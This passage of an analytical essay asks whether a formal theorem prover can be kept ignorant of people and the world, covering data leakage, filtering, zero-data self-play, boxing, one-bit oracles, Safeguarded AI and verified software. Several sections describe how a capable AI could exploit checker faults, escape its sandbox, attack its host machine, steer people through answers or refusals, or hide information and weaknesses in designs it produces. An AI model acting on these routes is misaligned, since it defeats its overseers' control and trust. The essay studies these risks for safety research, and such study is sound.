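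Developers could delete whole topics from the library, such as physics, probability and the theory of computation. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would weaken a prover. Some of these topics supply lemmas to others, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that solving typical Lean benchmark problems depends on knowing many results from particular fields. The only way to remove everything the library reveals about people and the world is to start from the axioms, and the small systems that have done this are much weaker than provers with a library.

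### Tactics and human proofs

Tactics reveal something about the people who wrote them, because they automated the steps they found tedious. Mathlib's `linarith`, for example, proves linear inequalities, which are very common in human proofs and boring to prove by hand. Lemmas tagged for `simp` rewrite x + 0 to x and never the reverse, which shows a preference for short expressions. A non-human intelligence would probably share that preference, so I expect such habits to reveal less about people than the choice of theorems does.

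Developers may overlook what a proof assistant's messages reveal. Lean's error messages describe in English why a tactic failed, and by default Lean stops a command that exceeds a limit on computation. A prover that reads these messages sees human language and can learn that computation is limited. Developers can easily replace each message with a code number.

Human proofs contain more personal habits, such as the names people give their assumptions. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (2024) describes removing these names from recorded Coq proofs. For example, `intros H`, which names an assumption H, becomes `intros ?`, which makes Coq choose a name. This breaks an ordinary proof script, because later steps refer to H, but it works for a prover that represents assumptions as points in a graph. The paper notes that names may remain inside complicated tactics. Training DeepHOL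 without human proofs lowered its success rate by less than four percentage points, so dropping them may be simpler than cleaning them.

Dropping the tactics is harder. Li's test allowed only basic ones, such as `rw` and induction, and ruled out `simp` and `linarith`. This is practical for elementary arithmetic, but AlphaProof's proof of the IMO 2020 inequality relied on `nlinarith` for its algebra. A prover without such a tactic would have to find every algebraic step itself.

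### Competition problems

Contest problems often contain traces of when they were written. The benchmark miniF2F has a theorem called `imo_1959_p1`, and renaming it removes the date. But contest setters also like to use the current year as a number in the problem itself. For example, IMO 1981 defined a function f by three equations and asked for f(4, 1981). In a large collection of such problems, numbers between about 1960 and the present would probably occur more often than numbers slightly outside that range. A learner could notice this and estimate when people compiled the collection from where the excess stops.

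Other numbers come from daily life, such as the 12 and 60 in equations about clock hands or the 100 in a percentage problem. The difficulty of the problems is also informative. IMO contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, so a prover that practises on many IMO problems could form a rough idea of what clever humans can do in that time.

Developers could replace the telltale numbers with random ones, but this would make many of the statements false. Alternatively, a program could generate the problems. AlphaGeometry trained on problems generated from random figures and still reached olympiad level. This is harder outside geometry, since Minimo's conjecturer drifted towards longer and longer statements and STP needed human problems to avoid similar drift.

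### General text

Text pretraining makes the other channels almost irrelevant. A model trained on billions of words from the web, as AlphaProof's network was, can learn far more about people and the world from that text than from decimal digits. Even mathematics papers include authors' names, universities, acknowledgements and applications.

Developers could try to filter out training data about things they don't want a model to know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier,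 which decided whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of other subjects, common sense or reading.

The researchers then tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. This worked far less well on the filtered models than on models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading suppression method, but it restored nothing to the filtered models. This supports the case for an ignorant prover, because teaching a model knowledge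 it never acquired seems harder than recovering knowledge that was suppressed. But the relearning text was only about 1/1,800 as long as the original training data, and a determined developer could use much more.

The filtered models could still use information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. A prover might likewise know nothing about people at first but begin to reason about them once someone gave it a document.

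O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data to make models even more ignorant of the subject. It didn't help, and it often improved the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess the answers. Training a prover on fictional facts about people may backfire in the same way, since the fiction still teaches it what people are like in general.

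Filtering also works only when the unwanted topic is a small part of the data. Developers can remove 8% of documents and still train a good model, but nearly all text is by people, about people or both. A filter strict enough to keep a prover from learning anything about people would leave little besides formulas, and the developers would be back to training from scratch.

### Models that train on no outside data

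*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) reports a possible substitute for text as training data. The method trains two small networks together from random weights. A generator writes short computer programs, and a learner tries to predict their output one symbol at a time. For example, one program starts with 1 and keeps adding 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.

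The programming language has eight basic instructions and some shorthand for common combinations. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the generator can't get stuck the way a random network writing Lean would. The language can also express any computation, so it doesn't favour any particular subject.

Cowsik and colleagues had to decide which programs to reward. They first considered rewarding those whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by printing random symbols. Purgał and Kaliszyk worried about a similar problem with statements based on hash functions. The reward they chose is high if the output would push the learner's parameters along the direction in which they have been moving since the halfway point of training so far:

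```
reward = | Σ_i  g_i · s_i · d_i |
```

Here d_i is how far parameter i has moved, g_i is how strongly the new output would push it, and s_i is a scaling factor from the training algorithm. Suppose the learner has two parameters, which have moved by 2 and 0, and both scaling factors are 1. An output that pushes them by 0.5 and 0.1 receives a reward of 1. Random symbols might push them by 0.05 and 0.6, which gets a reward of only 0.1. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly doesn't push them, so it gets no reward.

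The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while a random search would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner never trained on real data, but it became steadily better at predicting real text, images, music, speech, DNA and Metamath proofs as Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power.

They described this improvement with the formula L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computation, and E is a floor that more computation can't remove. For Metamath they found α = 0.129, which means that each tenfold increase in computation removes about 26% of the error above the floor. Earlier researchers had found an α of 0.17 for models trained directly on mathematics, which corresponds to about 32%. These figures describe only how quickly the models improve, and a model that never sees real data has a higher floor.

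Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by distinguishing universal structure from contingent information. Universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and simple arithmetic, appears in many kinds of sequences. Contingent information consists of the facts, symbols and conventions of a particular world, which a learner can get only from that world. Because English contains repetition, the model can get better at predicting it without learning that people speak it. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, which covered the study in November 2026, also stresses that the method can't teach a system facts about reality.

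Even in this experiment, a little outside information leaked in, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by how well the models predicted web text and human DNA. Choosing among 1,000 combinations of settings would convey at most about ten bits of information, which is too little to explain the results. But the leak shows how easily outside data can influence a system that never trains on it.

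The study offers some hope for a prover without general knowledge of the world, because this kind of pretraining might give a randomly initialized network useful general skills before it attempts its first proof. Nobody has shown this yet. The networks in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the Metamath test measured only whether they could predict the next symbol of existing proofs.

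The same skills would also make leakage more serious. A 24-million-parameter model pretrained by self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. A prover pretrained this way would know no facts about the world but could learn them faster from any real-world data that leaked into its training.

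### Could a prover with no data learn that the physical world exists?

In the online exchange about a superhuman proof assistant, the side that thought mathematics couldn't reveal the physical world argued that developers could even train the prover on no data at all, in the style of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without being told the rules. A participant who agreed thought that adding computer programming would be riskier but still feasible. Developers would first have to "dehumanize" the code by removing variable names and anything else that might give clues about the real universe.

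The other side, which had pointed out how insecure computers are, replied that a prover is also a running program and doesn't need to know anything about people's daily lives to break out of the software that contains it. That software can also reveal facts about the machine that don't follow from the axioms, such as how long a step takes, when memory runs out and which inputs cause a crash. Provers have already exploited faults in checking software, and in doing so have learned something about a program rather than about mathematics.

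The essay *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argues that a well-designed sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, could block all such side channels without slowing the AI down. It says that if developers also chose the training data carefully, the AI would have zero probability of learning anything they hadn't given it, such as virology from data that contained none.

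This is too confident because it assumes a perfect sandbox and perfectly clean data. A sandbox can't help if the data treats the number 10 as special or includes contest years. But the pessimists' reply doesn't show that a prover would learn much. A few facts about timing and memory probably wouldn't give a system only slightly better than human mathematicians enough information to model human behaviour. The participant who wanted to clean the code conceded that a far more powerful system might escape without any direct knowledge of its operators.

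The octopus standard helps separate the two claims. Without any evidence, a prover could consider the possibility that something outside it is running its program, just as a person can. To learn what that something is like, it would need inputs that would be different in another universe. Pure mathematics provides none, a real computer provides a few, and people provide many more once they ask the prover to solve their own problems.

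## What safety work could a prover without world knowledge do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* raises this question in an unfinished dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob doubts that such an AI can be both safe and useful.

Alice keeps adding restrictions. She seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob finds a flaw each time. Even if the AI only says which of two policies is better, a hostile AI could use its answer to steer people towards a future it prefers. Alice finally proposes that people choose theorems in advance and the AI writes proofs in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. A checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that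 this might work, but says it's now useless.

Alice replies that they could ask whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Yudkowsky thinks the oracle would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's field by only about a week or a month, because most of MIRI's work was thinking up theorems rather than proving them. If the AI also suggested theorems, such as the outline of a design for another AI, it could hide something dangerous in the design. Yudkowsky concludes that people should say concretely how they would use a restricted AI to save the world, because the uses they think of often turn out to be unsafe or not very useful.

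Yudkowsky was more hopeful about the prover itself. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects his remarks from a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A pivotal act is an action that removes the immediate danger from advanced AI, for example by preventing anyone from building an uncontrolled one. He said that if an AI could perform such an act just by proving theorems, building that AI would immediately become the obvious line of research.

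He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. People might then build a "shallow mind" that learns an enormous number of simple proof patterns through self-play and searches very deeply, without understanding mathematics as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. Humans prove theorems with abilities they also use to make tools and deal with other people, so an AI that reasoned like a human mathematician might also learn to manipulate people. He thought a prover built around an outer search like AlphaZero's might avoid this.

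### Replies to the challenge

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes that the prover's owners use it to make over $100 billion in fields such as finance and materials science. They would spend the money on an intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and build international support for a ban. The prover would also help the agency break widely used cryptography and find unknown flaws in software.

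A reader objected that this is two plans, one to get rich and one to save the world with the money, and that plenty of clever people are already trying to get rich with AI. The essay's author agreed. The objection is serious because the prover mainly supplies money and the hard part is political. The plan also gives up the safety of taking only a single checked bit from the prover, because the owners would use its attacks on software in the real world.

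*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes a way to get a design from an AI while keeping its output strictly limited. A one-bit checker can only confirm that a design meeting some specification exists. If the AI could choose which design to hand over, it might choose one with a hidden flaw. The essay therefore suggests asking for a design that the question itself determines, such as the shortest valid one, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short.

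For example, suppose designs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the shortest valid ones are 011, 101 and 110. People can find the first of these with yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a valid design with fewer than 3 bits? | No |
| Is there one with exactly 3 bits? | Yes |
| Is there one with 3 bits that starts with 0? | Yes |
| Is there one with 3 bits that starts with 00? | No |
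| Is there one with 3 bits that starts with 010? | No |

The answer must be 011, regardless of the AI's preferences. The AI can justify a "yes" by showing a design to the checker, which then discards it. A "no" is harder to justify because it rules out every possible string.

The essay uses interactive proofs for this. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover, using random choices that the prover can't see. A standard example is a claim that two networks have different shapes. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the shapes differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. By a theorem known as IP = PSPACE, such a checker can verify the answer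 to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. This includes the "no" answers above.

The essay warns that interactive proofs might take the AI far more work than solving the problem, and that the AI could influence what people ask next by refusing or delaying answers. It calls refusal a potentially fatal obstacle, though people could compare several AIs or fix their list of questions in advance. A prover that knows nothing about people would help here, because it couldn't easily predict how they would react to a refusal.

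The main obstacle is that nobody has mathematically defined the questions that matter most. According to the essay, the AI could produce software to a given specification, but this wouldn't be enough for a pivotal act. Designs for molecular machines would be enough, but it isn't clear that anyone could write the specification for them.

In one online discussion, a participant hoped that part of the alignment problem could become a theorem that a decision procedure with certain good properties exists. Another considered a procedure that takes a description of what each action leads to and returns an action. It's trivial to prove that some procedure picks the best action, because one that tries every action does. The proof gets harder if the procedure must also be fast, but somebody still has to describe the world correctly and say which outcomes are good. The second participant thought these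 two tasks were most of the work, and that anyone who could define "aligned" in mathematics would have nearly solved the problem already.

### The three parts of a safety proof

David Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, separates these tasks more precisely. His thesis launched a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. The programme needs three kinds of mathematical object to show that a system is safe:

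- A world model describes the possible states of the system and its surroundings, and how they change.
- A specification says which behaviour is acceptable. For example, it might limit the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
- A proof certificate is evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that a simple program can check.

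Some useful properties concern only an AI's inputs and outputs, for example, that a tiny change to an image doesn't change how a network classifies it. But Dalrymple argues that guaranteeing physical safety also requires a model of the environment, and that teams of people must audit this model because the guarantee depends on it.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe four steps towards proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The steps are to discover the necessary knowledge and algorithms, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. They consider writing the code and proving it correct the hard steps, and they treat finding the proof as a search problem.

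They are confident in the search partly because of Evariste, which they say proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems "with no human input whatsoever", but Evariste had first learned from human proofs and mathematics papers. They also say it's quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. That is easy to write in English, but a formal version has to define access and describe the computer. If the description leaves out power consumption, for example, the proof doesn't rule out attackers working out a password by measuring how much power the computer uses.

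### A water tank

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow. A controller reads the level once a minute and sets a valve, which takes a minute to respond. The tank starts empty with the valve closed.

```
World model:    next level = level + inflow − use
                inflow is at most 10 if the valve is open, and 0 if it is closed
                use is never negative
Controller:     the valve will be open next minute if the level is now at most 80,
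                and closed otherwise
Specification:  the level never exceeds 100
```

A prover could try to show that if the level is at most 100 now, it will be at most 100 a minute later. This attempt fails because a level of 98 with the valve open could lead to 108. The proof also needs the fact that the level is at most 90 whenever the valve is open. This is true because the valve is open only if the level was at most 80 a minute earlier, and at most 10 litres can have flowed in since then. So if the valve is open now, the level a minute later is at most 100, and if it's closed, the level can't rise.

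A prover that knows nothing about water could find this fact and complete the proof. It could also show that opening the valve at 85 would be unsafe, because the level could go from 85 to 95 to 105. But it couldn't know how much water the pipe delivers. If the pressure rises and the valve lets in 12 litres a minute, the level can go from 80 to 92 to 104, and the tank overflows even though the proof is still valid for the model.

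The prover also couldn't check whether the specification describes what people want. For example, a controller that never opens the valve meets the specification but leaves everyone without water.

| Part | In the example | Could an ignorant prover supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | At most 10 litres a minute, a valve that responds within a minute | No, somebody has to measure the pipe and valve |
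| Specification | No overflow, and presumably enough water to use | No, but it can find behaviour that meets a draft, which people can then reject |
| Controller | Open the valve at 80 litres or less | Yes, once it has the other two parts |
| Proof | "If the valve is open, the level is at most 90" | Yes |

The world model itself leaks information about the world to the prover. A few numbers about a tank reveal almost nothing, but Dalrymple's example of a specification is about injuries to people. A prover working on that would need a mathematical description of how people get hurt, and perhaps of how they react to the machine. The proofs that matter most for human safety may therefore require developers to give the prover some of the knowledge they had kept from it.

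### Self-play on proofs about programs

Software is a better match for a prover without world knowledge, because a program is already a formal object. Researchers have tried self-play on proofs about programs, with and without a pretrained language model.

*Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, by Jonathan Laurent and André Platzer, is about loops. Here is a program of the kind they studied:

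```
x = 1
y = 0
while y < 1000:
    x = x + y
    y = y + 1
assert x >= y
```

To prove that the last line always holds, a prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after each pass. It can start with x ≥ y, which holds after a pass only if x + y ≥ y + 1, meaning x ≥ 1. In turn, x ≥ 1 stays true after a pass if y ≥ 0, which always remains true because y only grows. The invariant is therefore x ≥ y, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 together. The fact about the open valve served the same purpose for the tank.

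Laurent and Platzer expressed this method as a general strategy that leaves some choices open. When a proof step fails, a procedure suggests assumptions that would repair it, and a neural network trained by AlphaZero's method chooses among them. In the simplest version, the network receives a reward of 1 for a success, minus 0.2 for each fact in the invariant, and −1 for a failure, so the three-part invariant above would earn 0.4.

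A second network, the teacher, learns to write the practice problems. A program first draws random requirements, for example that the loop must contain an if-statement. The teacher chooses an invariant and then writes code that fits it. It loses reward for every requirement it misses. The penalty prevents it from writing only the easiest valid problems, such as programs whose final check repeats the condition that ended the loop.

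The teacher produced 50,000 problems, and the whole training run took about 16 hours on one desktop computer. Laurent and Platzer then tested the solver on Code2Inv, a set of 132 small C programs written independently of their system. To their surprise, their strategy solved every problem within a few seconds using ordinary tree search and no learning at all. They therefore measured how often the solver found an invariant of the smallest possible size without any search:

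| How the choices were made | Problems solved without search |
|---|---|
| At random | 18.4% |
| By a network trained on problems from an untrained teacher | 39.7% |
| By a network trained on problems from a trained teacher | 61.5% |

They consider this the more important test because real software has loops inside loops and functions that call other functions. If a system needed 100 tries at each of five nested levels, it might need ten billion in total. The results show that a network can learn good judgement about programs from problems that another network sets. But people contributed the search strategy and the list of requirements that kept the problems varied, and the search strategy was enough to solve the benchmark by itself. Laurent and Platzer say that writing such requirements for new fields could take a lot of engineering.

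In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write Rust programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, checks the result. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, and a set of specifications that originally came from people.

In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification. The researchers label a specification easy if at least 80% of the attempts pass, medium if 20% to 80% do, hard if some but fewer than 20% do, and impossible if none do. They show a proposer 12 labelled examples and ask it for new specifications of each difficulty. The solver then trains on at most one verified solution per specification, and the next round begins with the larger set of specifications. The main experiment took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

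The table shows how often the first attempt at a problem succeeded. The systems hadn't practised on the problems in the first two rows, but they had practised on the specifications in the third:

| Test | AlphaVerus (prompting only) | Expert iteration, no new specifications | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 78 problems | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval, 85 problems | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
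| Dafny2Verus, 274 problems | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |

The checker was essential. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its solutions, verified or not, the 65.6% success rate fell to 31.8%, slightly below expert iteration without new specifications. Removing the difficulty labels reduced it only to 60.2%. The labels gave only rough control over difficulty, since the solver passed 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard. Generating 32,000 new specifications a round instead of 4,000 raised success from 59.5% to 74.3%.

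Verus can't check whether a specification is worth having. The paper gives the example of a function whose specification requires sorted output. If that were the only requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

The two systems received very different help:

| Human input | Laurent and Platzer | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Yes | Yes |
| Library and tactics | Search strategies for the solver and teacher, and a procedure for arithmetic | Verus and its automatic prover |
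| Problem statements | None | 274 specifications to start from, or the test's own specifications |
| Proofs | None | A worked example in the prompt, and any the base model had seen |
| General text | None | Yes, through the base model |

Only Laurent and Platzer's system might qualify as a prover without world knowledge, and it handles single loops over whole numbers. Wilf and colleagues' system writes whole programs, but it relies on a model trained on human code and text before self-play began.

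### Competing with general models

General models already do this work on a far larger scale. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a framework in which Gemini agents verify software in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents verified the compiled library that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to show that the machine instructions behave as specified. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, the project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before they could do this for all software.

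ETV Bharat (2026) reports, in Punjabi, that researchers and several models together turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every one. The agents then produced the proofs and flagged parts for people to check again. The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure.

A prover without world knowledge could have contributed only after someone had written the specifications. General models also help write specifications, so a developer who wants verified software has little commercial reason to build a separate, narrower system.

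ARIA has reached a similar conclusion about specialised systems in general. Dalrymple's original plan already used pretrained frontier models for every AI component and included a dedicated team to adapt them. He cancelled the selection of that team because he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to "come online soon by default" (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). According to Nora Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme moved the £18 million meant for this work into tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

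Ammann expects that as AI takes over proof search, people will mainly need to understand and audit the specifications and assumptions. This supports Bob's point that most of the work is thinking up the theorems. But it weakens his claim that a prover is useless, because verified software is valuable even if it isn't pivotal. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems. Bob would call this a small contribution, and he'd be right if all that counts is a single act that removes the danger. The firewall is more valuable to someone who thinks safety will come from many partial defences.

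Keeping a prover ignorant of the world helps with risks that the proof kernel doesn't check. The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a developer who only wants to know whether a fixed theorem is true can use a general model without trusting it at all. But a capable AI might attack the computer it runs on while searching for a proof, or it might choose a harmful solution when the specification allows several.

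Even a tiny specification like the tank's can leave a lot of freedom. Any whole-number threshold from 0 to 80 litres is safe, so an AI that designs the controller can choose among 81 answers and could hide about six bits of information in its choice. Asking for the highest safe threshold leaves only one answer, 80. The specification of a large program leaves far more freedom, and nobody could pin down every detail. An AI that understands its users could use that freedom to put a weakness where they would overlook it, while a prover that knows nothing about them would have much less idea of where to put it.

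A prover without world knowledge therefore seems worth its narrowness mainly when developers need a system so capable that they can't trust it, and can state the whole task formally. They could then use a weaker general model that they can oversee to help write the world model and specification, and use the prover only for proof search. The general model would still need checking, but it would be the less capable of the two. Nobody seems to have built such a pair or estimated its cost. Today's small provers without world knowledge are much weaker than general models, so in a pair built now the general model would be the more capable one.

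Proofs about software also require some knowledge of the world. Before AlphaProof Code's agents could prove anything about Signal, they had to define how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program. A prover without world knowledge would need the same definitions. It would learn nothing about people from them, but it would learn a great deal about the kind of machine it was probably running on, which is what it would need to know to attack that machine.
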